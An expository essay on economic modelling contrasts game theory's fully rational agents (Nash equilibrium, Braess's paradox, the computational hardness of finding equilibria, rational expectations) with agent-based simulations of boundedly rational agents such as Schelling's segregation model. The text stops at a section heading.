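# Fully Rational and Boundedly Rational Agents: Game Theory and Agent-Based Modelling Compared

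## Two ways to model many interacting agents

Game theory and agent-based modelling are two ways of modelling systems of many decision-makers who affect one another, such as markets, traffic and cities. Game theorists usually assume that everyone picks the best available action and correctly anticipates what the others will do, and then work out mathematically which outcomes fit that assumption. Such decision-makers are called *fully rational agents*. Agent-based modellers write rules for individuals and simulate a large number of them on a computer to see what they do together. These individuals are mostly *boundedly rational agents*, which have limited information, memory or computing ability and rely on rules of thumb, learning or approximate optimisation.

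Suppose 1,000 commuters drive into a city every morning, either over a bridge or round a ring road. The bridge takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars on it. The ring road takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars on it. How many drivers will use the bridge?

A game theorist looks for the division at which no driver could gain by switching roads. That division is 750 drivers on the bridge and 250 on the ring road. Both routes then take 25 minutes, and anyone who switches lengthens the queue on the other road and arrives about a second later. This solution does not determine which 750 drivers take the bridge or how the drivers came to divide that way.

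An agent-based modeller has to decide how each driver chooses a road. Suppose each driver takes whichever road was quicker the day before. If the drivers start evenly divided, the bridge takes 20 minutes and the ring road 30, so the next day all 1,000 take the bridge and spend 30 minutes there. The day after, they all take the ring road and spend 40. They keep alternating forever, and every journey after the first day takes longer than the game theorist's 25 minutes. If instead only one in twenty of the drivers on the slower road switches each day, the bridge fills to about 750 cars in two weeks and then hovers between roughly 710 and 765, with journey times always within a minute of 25.

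In practice, traffic modelling has moved to the second approach. Axtell and Farmer, who advocate the method, recount in their long survey *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance* that engineers used to model traffic as a fluid in a pipe. In the mid-1990s, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory instead gave driving rules to individual vehicles, and their TRANSIMS program soon simulated whole cities with millions of vehicles.

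### The terms

An *agent* is any decision-maker in a model, such as a driver, a firm or a household. Game theorists often say "player". A *payoff* is a number for how good an outcome is for an agent. For the commuters, fewer minutes mean a higher payoff. A *strategy* is an agent's plan of action. On a single morning it is a choice of road, but over many mornings it might be "take the bridge unless it was slower yesterday". A *best reply* is the action with the highest payoff given the others' actions. If 800 other drivers are on the bridge, the best reply is the ring road. In a *Nash equilibrium*, every agent's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies, as in the division of 750 and 250.

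The mathematician John Nash set this out in 1950 for any finite number of players, each with a finite list of actions. In *Equilibrium points in n-person games*, he also allowed *mixed strategies*, which choose among actions with set probabilities, so that payoffs become averages over the possible outcomes. Some games have no equilibrium without them. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an opponent who notices that a player always plays rock can win every time. The only equilibrium, as Bowling and Veloso (2004) explain in *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents*, has both players choosing each action with probability one third. Nash proved that every such finite game has at least one equilibrium once mixed strategies are allowed. In the commuters' game, there is one in which each driver takes the bridge with a probability of almost exactly three quarters. The drivers need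 not actually choose at random, because the probabilities can also be read as the other players' guesses about what a player will do, as Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) do in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*.

Something is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), each student in a class has learned that the instructor will be late, but may think she is the only one who knows. When a student says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge. Game theorists often apply the idea to the payoffs of a game and the rationality of its players.

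Economists make a related assumption about forecasts. Agents have *rational expectations* when their forecasts equal those implied by the model. If snow falls on random mornings, commuters with rational expectations will still misjudge particular days, but they will be right on average, because in effect they forecast with the modeller's equations.

An *agent-based model* (ABM) is a computer simulation in which many agents follow stated rules and the behaviour of the whole results from their interaction. Axtell and Farmer stress how much the rules can vary. Agents in one model might seek greater utility, while a firm in another might cut its prices by 5% when its stocks exceed a target. *Emergence* is the appearance of a pattern in the whole that nobody wrote into the parts. Traffic jams form although no driver has a rule for making one, and the commuters end up near 750 although their rule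 doesn't contain that number. An ABM may well end up near an equilibrium, but it gets there through what the agents do, without the modeller having "imposed by fiat" that it should.

### Simon's bounded rationality

The idea of a boundedly rational agent comes from Herbert Simon. His *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) lists what the "economic man" of theory has to do: attach a payoff to every possible outcome, rank all the outcomes consistently, and know which outcome follows from each choice, or at least the probability of each outcome. Simon saw no evidence that people do these calculations in situations of any complexity. He wanted instead a model of rational choice by what a 1953 draft called "organisms of limited computational ability".

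Simon's example is a person selling a house who considers $15,000 an acceptable price. Offers come in one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next, so the seller takes the first offer of at least $15,000. This rule treats offers of $16,000 and $25,000 as equally satisfactory, though a rational seller would prefer the larger. Simon defended it partly on the grounds that the seller may never have both offers at once, and partly because dividing offers into good enough and not good enough may reasonably approximate a finer scale of value. Such a rule can also greatly reduce the effort of choosing. Simon estimated that eight moves by each side in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ lines of play. By looking only for a clearly winning position and stopping when he found one, he needed to examine fewer than 100 lines in two test positions.

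Simon called this way of choosing *satisficing*. The agent searches until some option meets an aspiration level, then stops. The phrase "bounded rationality" followed in 1957. Unlike Simon, economists have often taken a bounded agent to be one that still maximises once the modeller counts the costs of searching and thinking among the constraints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* traces this reading to work on the costs of information. But an agent who must also work out how much thinking is worthwhile has a harder problem than before. Simon granted that satisficing could be formally described in this way, but thought that doing so hid the shift from asking what the best solution is to asking how anyone could find a reasonable one.

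Herbert Simon's *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976) distinguishes two kinds of rationality. Behaviour is *substantively rational* when it is the right choice for the agent's goal in the given circumstances. It is *procedurally rational* when the agent reached it by sensible deliberation. Finding the cheapest diet that meets a set of nutritional limits is a problem of substantive rationality. Given the prices, it has one solution, so an economist who knows the goal can predict the diet without knowing anything about the dieter's mind. There is also a shortest route through a large number of cities, but no computer can try every order, so the useful question is the procedural one of which method finds a good route with tolerable effort.

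A fairly sensible procedure can lead to a poor choice, even in quite simple cases. In one experiment that Simon cites, people were rewarded for each correct guess of the next symbol in a random sequence that was 70% one symbol and 30% another. Always guessing the common symbol gives 70% right, but almost everyone instead looked for a pattern, guessed each symbol about as often as it appeared, and got 58%. Their choices were a mistake, but looking for a pattern is less foolish than it seems, because plenty of sequences outside a laboratory do have patterns.

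### Three assumptions in one package

The diet problem has a single right answer because the food does not react to the dieter, whereas a driver's best choice depends on what other drivers do. Simon found this difficulty in the work of Antoine Augustin Cournot, the nineteenth-century economist who studied markets with only a few producers, and called it the "permanent and ineradicable scandal of economic theory". Each firm's most profitable output depends on its rivals' output, so a firm cannot choose its output just by setting out to maximise profit. To resolve this, Cournot assumed that each firm treats its rivals' output as fixed. Simon thought that game theory had merely demonstrated how deep the problem goes. That seems too harsh, since Nash equilibrium does give an answer, but it does so by assuming that agents not only optimise but also hold correct beliefs about each other.

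A game called Chicken shows how much this adds. Two players each choose whether to give way or press on. If both give way, each gets 3. If only one gives way, that player gets 2 and the other gets 4. If both press on, each gets 0. Let α be the probability that a player assigns to the other's giving way. Giving way is then worth 3α + 2(1 − α) = α + 2, and pressing on is worth 4α, so pressing on is better whenever α is above two thirds. If both players are that optimistic, both press on and get 0, even though each has optimised. Game theorists call play *rationalizable* if it is consistent with common knowledge that each player optimises. All four outcomes in Chicken are rationalizable, but only the two in which exactly one player gives way are Nash equilibria in definite actions.

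Aumann and Brandenburger showed that two players' expectations form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational and knows what the other expects. Common knowledge is not needed. With three or more players, the expectations must be common knowledge, and the players must share a common prior, meaning that they would hold the same probabilities if they had the same information. *Rationality and Knowledge in Game Theory*, a survey of such results, ends by expressing dissatisfaction with them as a justification of Nash equilibrium, partly because of doubts about the common prior.

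So "fully rational" combines the assumptions that agents optimise, that their beliefs about one another are correct, and that the system is at equilibrium. If agents optimise on correct beliefs, the system is at equilibrium by definition, but optimising alone is not enough. The commuters who all rushed to yesterday's quicker road chose the road that would have been best if traffic had stayed the same, and they never settled. Equilibrium can also arise without anyone anticipating what others will do. If one driver on the slower road switches each day, starting from an even split, the number of drivers on the bridge reaches 750 after 250 days and stays there.

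Adaptive learning models lie between standard game theory and the typical ABM. Their agents play a game repeatedly and adjust to what has happened so far.

| Assumption | Standard game theory | Adaptive learning models | Typical ABMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents optimise | Kept | Partly kept: agents choose, or drift towards, what does best against past play | Usually dropped in favour of rules of thumb, though some agents try to optimise |
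| Beliefs about others are correct | Kept | Dropped at the start; beliefs may become correct if play settles | Dropped; agents may have no beliefs about others at all |
| The system is at equilibrium | Kept; the modeller solves for it | Not assumed; a possible resting point | Not assumed; may emerge, or totals may hold steady while individuals keep changing |

The middle column is more closely tied to game theory than it may appear. Bowling and Veloso point out that if agents who learn best replies to one another settle on fixed strategies, those strategies must form a Nash equilibrium. They also found that limits on the agents can eliminate the equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, learners who must always pick one action with certainty have no equilibrium.

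### A short history

Game theory became a subject of its own with *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. They solved two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and approached larger games through the coalitions that players might form. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, dropped the coalitions and assumed that each participant acts alone, without communicating or collaborating. This assumption suits a crowd of strangers much better, since commuters do not negotiate over who gets the bridge.

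Rational expectations and bounded rationality came from the same group of researchers. John Muth, who proposed rational expectations in 1961 in a model of market prices, had been Simon's colleague and had written with him about how factories should schedule production. Muth assumed that firms' forecasts were as good as those of the economist's own theory. Simon wanted to know how firms actually forecast. He called the proposal "ingenious and important" but doubted that even confirming that forecasts were unbiased would reveal much about human reasoning.

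Simon's colleagues Richard Cyert and James March took the other direction and built computer models of how a firm decides, based on close study of real decisions. Others then modelled whole populations. Around 1970 the economist Thomas Schelling moved two kinds of coins around a chessboard to study how neighbourhoods segregate. The social scientist James Sakoda had developed a checkerboard model earlier. It grew out of his 1949 dissertation and drew in part on his own incarceration in an internment camp for Japanese Americans. The Santa Fe Institute's *Agent-Based Modeling* notes that Schelling's version gets the credit.

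In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Theorists had shown that when the same two players meet repeatedly, a great many strategies can be part of an equilibrium, so equilibrium theory did little to predict what people would do. This led the political scientist Robert Axelrod to turn to computer tournaments in the early 1980s. He invited colleagues to submit strategies as programs and played them all against one another. The winner was tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It won again in a second tournament with new entries.

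By the late 1980s economists, physicists and computer scientists were meeting in a former convent in New Mexico, the early home of the Santa Fe Institute, and discussing simulating an economy from its individuals up. That setting produced an artificial stock market with computer traders. In 1996 Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell published *Growing Artificial Societies*; Axtell later wrote the survey with Farmer. The agents in the book's model, Sugarscape, need sugar to live, can see only a few squares in each direction, and move to the free square in view with the most sugar.

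## Fully rational agents: how an equilibrium prediction is derived

To derive an equilibrium prediction, a game theorist first lists the players, the actions open to each, and each player's payoff from every combination of actions. The theorist then works out each player's best reply to whatever the others might do, and looks for a combination in which everybody's action is a best reply to everybody else's.

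### Braess's road network

In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess described a road network in which a new road makes every journey longer. In the usual textbook version, 4,000 drivers travel each morning from Start to End, through either town A or town B. The narrow road from Start to A takes T/100 minutes when T cars are on it, and the wide road from A to End always takes 45 minutes. The route through B has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order, with the wide one from Start to B and the narrow one from B to End.

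The players are the 4,000 drivers, each has two possible actions, and a shorter journey is a higher payoff. If k of the other 3,999 drivers go through A, a driver takes (k + 1)/100 + 45 minutes through A and (4,000 − k)/100 + 45 minutes through B. So A is the best reply if k is 1,999 or less, and B is the best reply if k is 2,000 or more. All the drivers can make their best reply at once only if exactly 2,000 take each route. Everyone then drives for 20 + 45 = 65 minutes, and a driver who switched routes would take 65.01 minutes.

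Now the city opens a one-way shortcut from A to B that takes practically no time. The drivers gain a third route, Start–A–B–End. Even with all 4,000 cars on it, the narrow road to A takes only 40 minutes, so it is always quicker to reach B through A than by the 45-minute road. For the same reason, it is always quicker to get from A to End through B. Every driver therefore takes the shortcut whatever the others do, and each trip takes 40 + 0 + 40 = 80 minutes. Anyone who went back to an old route would take 85.

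The shortcut adds 15 minutes to each driver's trip, or 1,000 hours a morning across all drivers. They would all save time if everyone ignored it, but no driver saves time by ignoring it alone, because the delay that one car causes on the narrow roads falls almost entirely on other people.

A planner could do slightly better than closing the shortcut. HEGL's *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem* points out that extra capacity cannot worsen the best average time a planner could achieve. In this network the best plan sends 500 drivers over the shortcut and 1,750 along each old route, for an average of 64.7 minutes. But drivers on the shortcut would take 45 minutes and the rest 67.5, so the rest would want to switch. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that when travel times rise in a straight line with traffic, letting drivers choose for themselves makes the total travel time at most a third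 longer than under the best plan, and in this network it is 24% longer.

The shortcut's effect depends on the amount of traffic. With fewer than 3,000 drivers it speeds everyone up, between 3,000 and 9,000 it slows everyone down, and above 9,000 nobody uses it. The original example, in Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger (2005), *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning*, an English translation of the 1968 paper, behaves in the same way. The extra road raises the journey time from 83 to 92 when six units of traffic cross the network, but it helps with two units and stays empty with twenty.

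The example shows why economists value this method. A theorist can predict the effect of a new road before anyone has driven on it, using only the travel times and the assumption that drivers want to arrive sooner. The theorist can also measure the gap between what is best for each driver and what is best for all of them. Nobody could have predicted the 80-minute travel time from traffic counts taken before the road opened, because no driver yet had a reason to use both narrow roads.

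Some evidence from real cities supports this. Traffic around Seoul sped up after the city removed the Cheonggye Expressway, and traffic in Stuttgart improved only after the city closed a newly built section of road. This evidence is weak, though, because real people give up some trips when a road disappears, which also reduces traffic, whereas every driver in Braess's model travels every day.

### What the players must know

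The 80-minute prediction needs much weaker assumptions than the 65-minute one. With the shortcut open, drivers only have to know the travel times and want to arrive early. Without the shortcut, a driver's best route depends on which routes the others take. A driver who expects most people to go through A will go through B, and vice versa. Both choices are rationalizable, so even common knowledge that every driver is rational does not rule out all 4,000 taking the same route and spending 85 minutes on it. To predict 65 minutes, the theorist must also assume that the drivers' expectations are correct.

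Aumann and Brandenburger proved that two players' expectations form a Nash equilibrium if the players know the payoffs, each other's rationality and each other's expectations. The game of Chicken shows why. Suppose pressing on is better for a player who thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to give way, and Ann and Bob are each 90% sure that the other will give way. If Ann knows that Bob is rational and is 90% sure she will give way, she can work out that he will press on, so she cannot still be 90% sure that he will give way.

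More generally, any action that Ann thinks Bob might take must be a best reply to what Bob expects of her, and the same is true with the names reversed. Their expectations then form a Nash equilibrium. In Chicken, only three pairs of expectations meet this condition. Either both are certain that Ann will give way and Bob won't, or both are certain of the reverse, or each thinks that the other will give way with probability two thirds.

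With three players this is not enough, because two of them can disagree about the third. Suppose Carol will choose heads or tails and doesn't mind which. Ann may bet on heads and Bob on tails. A bet wins 2 if it is right and loses 3 if it is wrong, so it is worth making only if the bettor is more than 60% confident. If Ann is 80% sure of heads and Bob is 80% sure of tails, both will bet, even if each knows exactly what the other expects. But they cannot both bet in a Nash equilibrium, because there Carol has one strategy and both expect it.

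This is why Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem for three or more players requires a common prior and expectations that are common knowledge. Aumann proved in 1976 that people with the same prior cannot have common knowledge that they assign different probabilities to an event. These assumptions are implausible for 4,000 commuters who have never met. The case for equilibrium in a large population therefore has to rest on something other than reasoning, such as experience.

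### Many equilibria

Even when players' expectations agree, there may be several equilibria they could agree on. Before the shortcut opens, any 2,000 of the drivers can be the ones who go through A, so the number of equilibria has more than 1,200 digits. The predicted journey time is still 65 minutes in all of them. Braess proved that the equilibrium traffic is unique whenever each route includes at least one road that gets slower with every extra car.

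The equilibria of a game often differ in ways that matter. A bank that has lent out most of its deposits can repay a few customers at once but not all of them. Each customer does best to leave their money in if they expect the others to do so, and to withdraw it if they expect a run. Both outcomes are equilibria of the same game, so a theorist who knows the customers, the bank and the payoffs still cannot predict whether the bank will survive. The theory can still inform policy, because a credible guarantee on deposits removes any reason to join a run and leaves only the equilibrium in which customers keep their money in the bank.

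Games often have several equilibria. Almost every two-player game has an odd number of them, and Chicken has three. Game theorists have proposed many ways to choose among equilibria. Thomas Schelling suggested that people settle on whichever option stands out, as two friends who have lost each other in a city might both go to the main station. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten constructed a general theory that selects one equilibrium in every game. None of these proposals has won general acceptance, and Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras write in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) that the problem "appears to have no principled, computationally feasible remedy".

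### The cost of finding an equilibrium

Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium, but his proof does not provide a quick way to find one. For road networks a quick way exists, because Braess showed that equilibrium traffic minimises a single quantity. This quantity is the sum, over all roads, of the travel times each road would have with one car on it, with two, and so on up to the actual number. When one driver changes route, the sum changes by as much as that driver's own journey time, so when it is at its lowest, no driver can gain by switching. Computers can find this minimum easily, even for large networks.

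Traffic planners in the 1960s had a less careful procedure, which added the traffic in slices and sent each slice down whichever route was quickest at that stage. When Braess tried it on his network with twenty units of traffic, the early slices went down the middle road, which carries no traffic at equilibrium, and using thinner slices did not correct the error. The minimising method works because every car delays the others equally, and it fails once the network carries both cars and lorries.

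In most games no such quantity exists, and the search can be much harder. Computer scientists describe its difficulty with a class of problems called PPAD, which Christos Papadimitriou defined in 1994. Each problem in the class amounts to finding the end of a path through an enormous number of points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out. The path starts at a point with an arrow out but none in. It can never return to a point it has already visited, so it must eventually end. Following the arrows always works, but a short description can define a path with more points than any computer could visit, and nobody knows a shortcut that works for every such path.

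PPAD contains the problems that a computer can quickly translate into a line-following problem. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium with three or more players is *PPAD-complete*, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended the result to two players. This means that a computer can also quickly turn any line-following problem into a game whose equilibrium reveals an end of the line. A fast method for finding equilibria in all games would therefore solve every problem in PPAD quickly.

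PPAD-completeness describes the hardest cases as games grow, so many games can still be easy to solve, including small games and two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. It differs from the better-known NP-completeness because many NP-complete problems are about whether a solution exists, and a Nash equilibrium always exists. PPAD-completeness also does not prove that a fast method is impossible. If P equalled NP, meaning that computers could quickly find any solution they can quickly check, equilibria would be easy to find. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on a blog by the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, describes the question of whether P equals NP as still open in December 2026. The hardness of finding equilibria is therefore still an assumption, though most specialists believe it.

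Two-player games are easier to solve if an approximate equilibrium is enough, meaning that no player could gain more than some small amount by switching. Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta found a method whose running time is about n to the power log n for a game with n actions per player. That is slower than what computer scientists call efficient, but far faster than exhaustive search. In *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?*, Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein (2015) conjectured that it is hard even to find a state in which all but a few players could gain only a little by switching. They showed that if finding such a state takes exponential time, no method for the two-player problem can be much faster than that of Lipton and colleagues. *OpenAI Math* (2026), a catalogue of results by an unreleased OpenAI model, now includes a theorem of the kind they wanted,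 a "quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD".

In October 2026, OpenAI's models refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long a standard problem in logic must take to solve. The new algorithm's running time is only slightly less than exponential (Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). The lower bounds for approximate equilibria depend on a separate but closely related hypothesis about following lines. That hypothesis allows for a saving of this size, so the bounds still hold.

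For systems of many agents, the results about networks matter more. Even if each player has only two actions and interacts with only three others, finding an approximate equilibrium can be PPAD-complete. Lu (2026), in *Pure Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games of Bounded Width Revisited*, showed that the time needed to decide whether a network game has an equilibrium without mixed strategies depends steeply on the network's *treewidth*, which is low for a network that branches like a tree and high for a tangled one. With two actions, three neighbours and a treewidth of ten, the standard method needs on the order of 2⁴⁰ steps, and Lu's needs about 2³⁰, a thousand times fewer. At a treewidth of 100, neither method is feasible.

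### Forecasting a whole population

Rational expectations can also require a lot of computation, but they did not in the model for which John Muth invented them. Firms in a single market decide how much to produce before they know the price. Suppose that, with everything measured as a deviation from its usual level, supply equals the expected price plus a shock, such as good weather, and each extra unit of supply lowers the price by half a unit. The firms expect a shock of 3. If they forecast the usual price, they will supply 3 extra units and the price will fall by 1.5. If they forecast a fall of 1.5, they will supply only 1.5 extra units and the price will fall by 0.75. Only a forecast of −1 comes true, because supply is then 2 units above normal and the price falls by 1. The firms need only this number, and finding it takes one line of algebra.

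In 1998 the economists Per Krusell and Anthony Smith studied a more realistic economy, in which households differ in income and wealth and all live through the same booms and recessions. A household deciding how much to save wants to know future interest rates, which depend on how much everyone else saves. Because rich and poor households save differently, a household with rational expectations has to forecast the distribution of wealth across the population, even though it cares only about its own income and the interest rate. *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (Moll, 2024) gives the example of someone thinking about a mortgage, who would have to predict who will own which assets across the economy.

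Shared shocks make this so hard. If households had only private luck, good and bad luck would cancel out across millions of them. The distribution would then follow a predictable path, and each household would need only a list of future interest rates. When random recessions hit everyone, the distribution itself becomes unpredictable, and each household needs a plan for every distribution that might arise. If a modeller sorts households into 20 wealth brackets and records the percentage in each as a whole number, there are already about 5 × 10²¹ possible distributions. Such a plan must satisfy an equation that mathematicians call the *master equation* and economists have nicknamed the "Monster equation".

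Krusell and Smith had households track a few statistics, such as average wealth, instead of the whole wealth distribution. In their model the average alone predicted interest rates almost perfectly, because all but the poorest households saved nearly the same share of any extra wealth. Moll accepts that this simplifies the computation but finds it hardly more believable, since people do not forecast the mean and variance of the wealth distribution before they borrow.

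*Mean field games* simplify a different part of the problem, the number of players. Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions developed them in the mid-2000s, as did Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines, working independently. Each agent responds to the crowd as a whole instead of to every other player. Suppose the commuters choose when to leave home. A driver needs to know how many cars will be on the road at each minute, but not whose they are. The modeller guesses a curve of traffic over time, works out the best departure time for each kind of driver, calculates the curve those departures would produce, and adjusts the guess until the two curves match.

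Mathematically, one equation is solved backwards in time, because the best choice now depends on what will happen later, and another is solved forwards, describing how the crowd moves as a result of those choices. The method works well when each agent has little effect on the others, as on Braess's narrow roads, where one more car adds 0.6 seconds, but badly for a market with four airlines. Shared shocks make the problem difficult again even in a large crowd. If it might snow during the morning, there is no single curve to guess, and drivers need a plan for every possible state of the traffic, which again requires the master equation.

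### Equilibrium without calculation

The usual defence of equilibrium is that it may describe what commuters and borrowers do, even though nobody thinks they solve these equations. Milton Friedman compared economic agents to an expert billiard player, who plays as if he knew the physics of colliding balls. Braess defended his road model similarly, though he distinguished his approach from game theory. He argued that two drivers who know the roads from experience will not keep choosing routes with different travel times. He did not regard the matter as settled, and in the slides of a later talk, *A Paradox on Traffic Networks*, he asked whether the paradox fits the psychology of drivers.

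This defence replaces an assumption about what people know with one about how they adjust, so it holds only where the adjustment works. People have to face much the same situation many times and learn how the alternatives would have turned out. Their mistakes have to cancel out, unlike those of the commuters who all took the road that had been quicker the day before. The adjustment also has to lead to an equilibrium and, where there are several, to the one the theorist predicts.

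No general result guarantees that players who adjust their strategies will reach an equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues note that nobody has found an adjustment process that is easy to carry out at each step and reaches an equilibrium in every game, and they conjecture that none exists unless every problem in PPAD is easy to solve. They show that working out even one step of a process that moves everyone straight towards an equilibrium is as hard as finding the equilibrium itself. The defence therefore has to be made for one kind of game at a time.

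The case for predicting equilibrium is strong for traffic. People drive the same roads every day and can compare times. Each switch to a quicker route also lowers the quantity that is smallest at equilibrium, provided that drivers don't all switch at once. The case is much weaker for mortgages and bank runs, since most people take out only a few mortgages in a lifetime and may never see a run.

Even for traffic, experience supports only part of the theorist's prediction. The method's great attraction was that it could predict the effects of a road nobody had used, but on the day the shortcut opens, drivers have no experience of it. The first driver to try it reaches End in about 40 minutes instead of 65. Others hear of this and follow, and the journey gets longer as they do. It reaches 80 minutes at the end of this process, and the equilibrium calculation doesn't show how many mornings that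 will take.

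## Boundedly rational agents: how a simulation produces its result

To find out what happens each morning after a new road opens, a modeller has to specify how drivers behave each morning. In an agent-based model (ABM), every agent has a starting position and a rule, and the computer works out what each agent does, step by step, until the modeller stops it. If the journey time settles at 80 minutes, it does so because of how the drivers behaved.

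To build an ABM, a modeller has to settle five things. Each agent needs a *state*, which is what the program stores about it. For a commuter this may only be yesterday's road, while a household in a model of a whole economy has an income, savings and a job. Each agent also needs a *behavioural rule* that turns its state, and whatever it can see, into an action. The modeller must decide who affects whom. Commuters affect one another only through the queues, but agents in other models trade with, copy or infect particular neighbours on a grid or a network. The modeller must also set the order in which agents are updated, because a computer usually handles one at a time. The fifth choice is what to measure, such as the number of cars on the bridge. Axtell and Farmer point out that an ABM normally has no equation linking such totals to individual behaviour. The program adds up what the agents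 did.

### Schelling's households

Thomas Schelling began his work on segregation with a line of households before he moved to a chessboard. A small ring of households is easy to work through by hand. Suppose red (R) and blue (B) households alternate in twelve houses around a lake. Each household looks at the two nearest houses on either side and is content if at least half of these four neighbours share its colour. A discontented household moves to the nearest place where it would be content, and the households it passes shift along by one. In the alternating ring, every household has exactly two neighbours of its own colour, so nobody wants to move.

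Now a red household sells its house to a blue one.

| Event | Houses 1 to 12 (12 is next to 1) | Discontented |
|---|---|---|
| Colours alternate | R B R B R B R B R B R B | nobody |
| A blue household buys house 1 | B B R B R B R B R B R B | 3, 11 |
| The red household in house 3 moves forward two places | B B B R R B R B R B R B | 4, 6, 11 |
| The blue household in house 6 moves back two places | B B B B R R R B R B R B | 8, 11 |
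| The blue household in house 8 moves forward two places | B B B B R R R R B B R B | 9, 11 |
| The red household in house 11 moves back two places | B B B B R R R R R B B B | nobody |

The sale leaves two red households with only one red neighbour each. The first of them moves next to another red household, which leaves the blue household in house 6 with three red neighbours out of four, and that household moves too. After four moves the colours have separated completely. On average, 75% of a household's neighbours now share its colour, up from 50%, although no household wanted more than half.

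Nobody wants to move from either the mixed ring or the divided one, so a game theorist would call both equilibria. In the simulation, though, the divided ring is more stable. One sale broke up the mixed ring, but if a red household buys a house in the middle of the blue stretch of the divided ring, it just moves to the red stretch. The economist Peyton Young later proved more generally that if households on a ring occasionally move by mistake, then over a very long time the system spends almost all of its time in separated arrangements.

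The same thing happens on a larger scale and with milder preferences. Axtell and Farmer show a grid of 50 by 50 squares with equal numbers of reds and blues, in which agents are content if at least three of their eight neighbours share their colour. Discontented agents move to any square where they would be content, and large blocks of a single colour form. Axtell and Farmer argue that this happens because far more of the possible arrangements look separated than mixed. NetLogo, a free program for building such models, includes a version of this one in which agents who want at least 30% of their neighbours to be like them end up with about 70%.

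### What one run proves

Axtell and Farmer call each run of an ABM a *sufficiency theorem*, a term they take from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. The theorem is that if the agents start in a certain state and follow certain rules, they will be in a definite new state after a certain number of interactions. For example, the twelve households in the ring end up separated, given that rule, that sale and that order of moves.

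A proof like this can refute a general claim, such as the claim that only strong prejudice can divide a city, but it cannot show how any particular city became divided. Axtell and Farmer print their grid beside a census map of Buffalo, New York, and note the "gross similarity". However, income differences, or banks that refused to lend in certain districts, could have produced much the same map.

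A single run is also weak evidence of what the same rules would do from another start. Most ABMs involve chance, for example in which agent moves next. The computer generates random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the *seed*, so the same seed always gives the same run. Modellers therefore repeat a simulation with many seeds and report the spread of results. They also run *parameter sweeps*, in which they vary the numbers in the rules.

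The example of commuters choosing between the bridge and the ring road shows why a sweep matters. Traffic on the bridge hovered close to 750 cars when one in twenty drivers on the slower road switched each day, and never settled when all of them did. If one in a hundred switches, traffic takes ten weeks to get there from an even split but then stays even closer to 750, between about 742 and 753. If one in five switches, it gets there in four days and then swings between about 600 and 800. A modeller who tried only one of these numbers could have reported, depending on the number, that drivers find the equilibrium or that they never do.

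The number of runs in a sweep grows quickly. A model with six parameters and ten values for each has a million combinations, and running each with 100 seeds takes 100 million runs, so most modellers can test only a sample of the combinations. Algebra gives the exact range of traffic levels in which the shortcut on Braess's network does harm, whereas a simulator would have to find that range by trying one level after another.

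### Where the rules come from

The simplest rule is to act at random. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker showed that even shoppers who choose at random buy less of something when its price rises, because they can no longer afford as much of it. If the price doubles, the most they can buy halves, and so does the average amount they buy.

Agents in models of whole economies most often follow rules of thumb. Steinbacher, Raddant and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in the agent-based modeling of economic and social behavior*, describe EURACE, a large model of the European economy. Its firms forecast sales from their past sales and set prices by adding a margin to their costs. Its shoppers choose among products at random, with probabilities that depend on price. In another model, villagers who share a forest adjust how much they cut when they notice the forest changing. They are satisficers in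 Simon's sense and never calculate a best amount.

Other agents learn. Some choose the best reply to what the other agents did last time. Some use reinforcement learning, becoming more likely to repeat actions that have worked well. Others keep several forecasting rules and follow the one with the best record, as the customers do in W. Brian Arthur's simulation of a crowded bar. Some modellers borrow *genetic algorithms* from computer science, which discard rules that do badly and recombine those that do well. Axtell and Farmer think these describe learning by a population better than learning by one person. In a few recent models, a language model makes the agents' decisions.

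Convenience affects these choices, as it does in game theory. Full rationality makes equations easier to solve, but it is hard to program because each agent would have to solve an equilibrium problem before acting. Axtell and Farmer observe that simple rules need very little computing power, so convenience and realism are both reasons to use them, which is grounds for some suspicion. The economist Thomas Sargent warned of getting lost in the "wilderness of bounded rationality", since there are countless ways to fall short of optimal behaviour and a modeller needs some reason to choose one.

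Laboratory experiments provide the best reasons for choosing one behavioural rule over another. In one study that Axtell and Farmer describe, the modeller built an ABM that reproduced an experiment, then changed the experiment's set-up and ran the model to predict what people would do. When the experiment was run with the new set-up, the results agreed well with the prediction. Modellers also ask experts how people in their field make decisions, or estimate behaviour from surveys, phone records and social media.

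A weaker method is to adjust the rules until the model's totals resemble real ones. Several different rules can produce the same totals, so a match is weak evidence that the rules are right. Steinbacher and colleagues complain that checks of ABMs against data too often stay at a "rudimentary level". Another method avoids the problem by using a rule so crude that nobody could believe in it and seeing how much of the usual result remains.

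### Traders with zero intelligence

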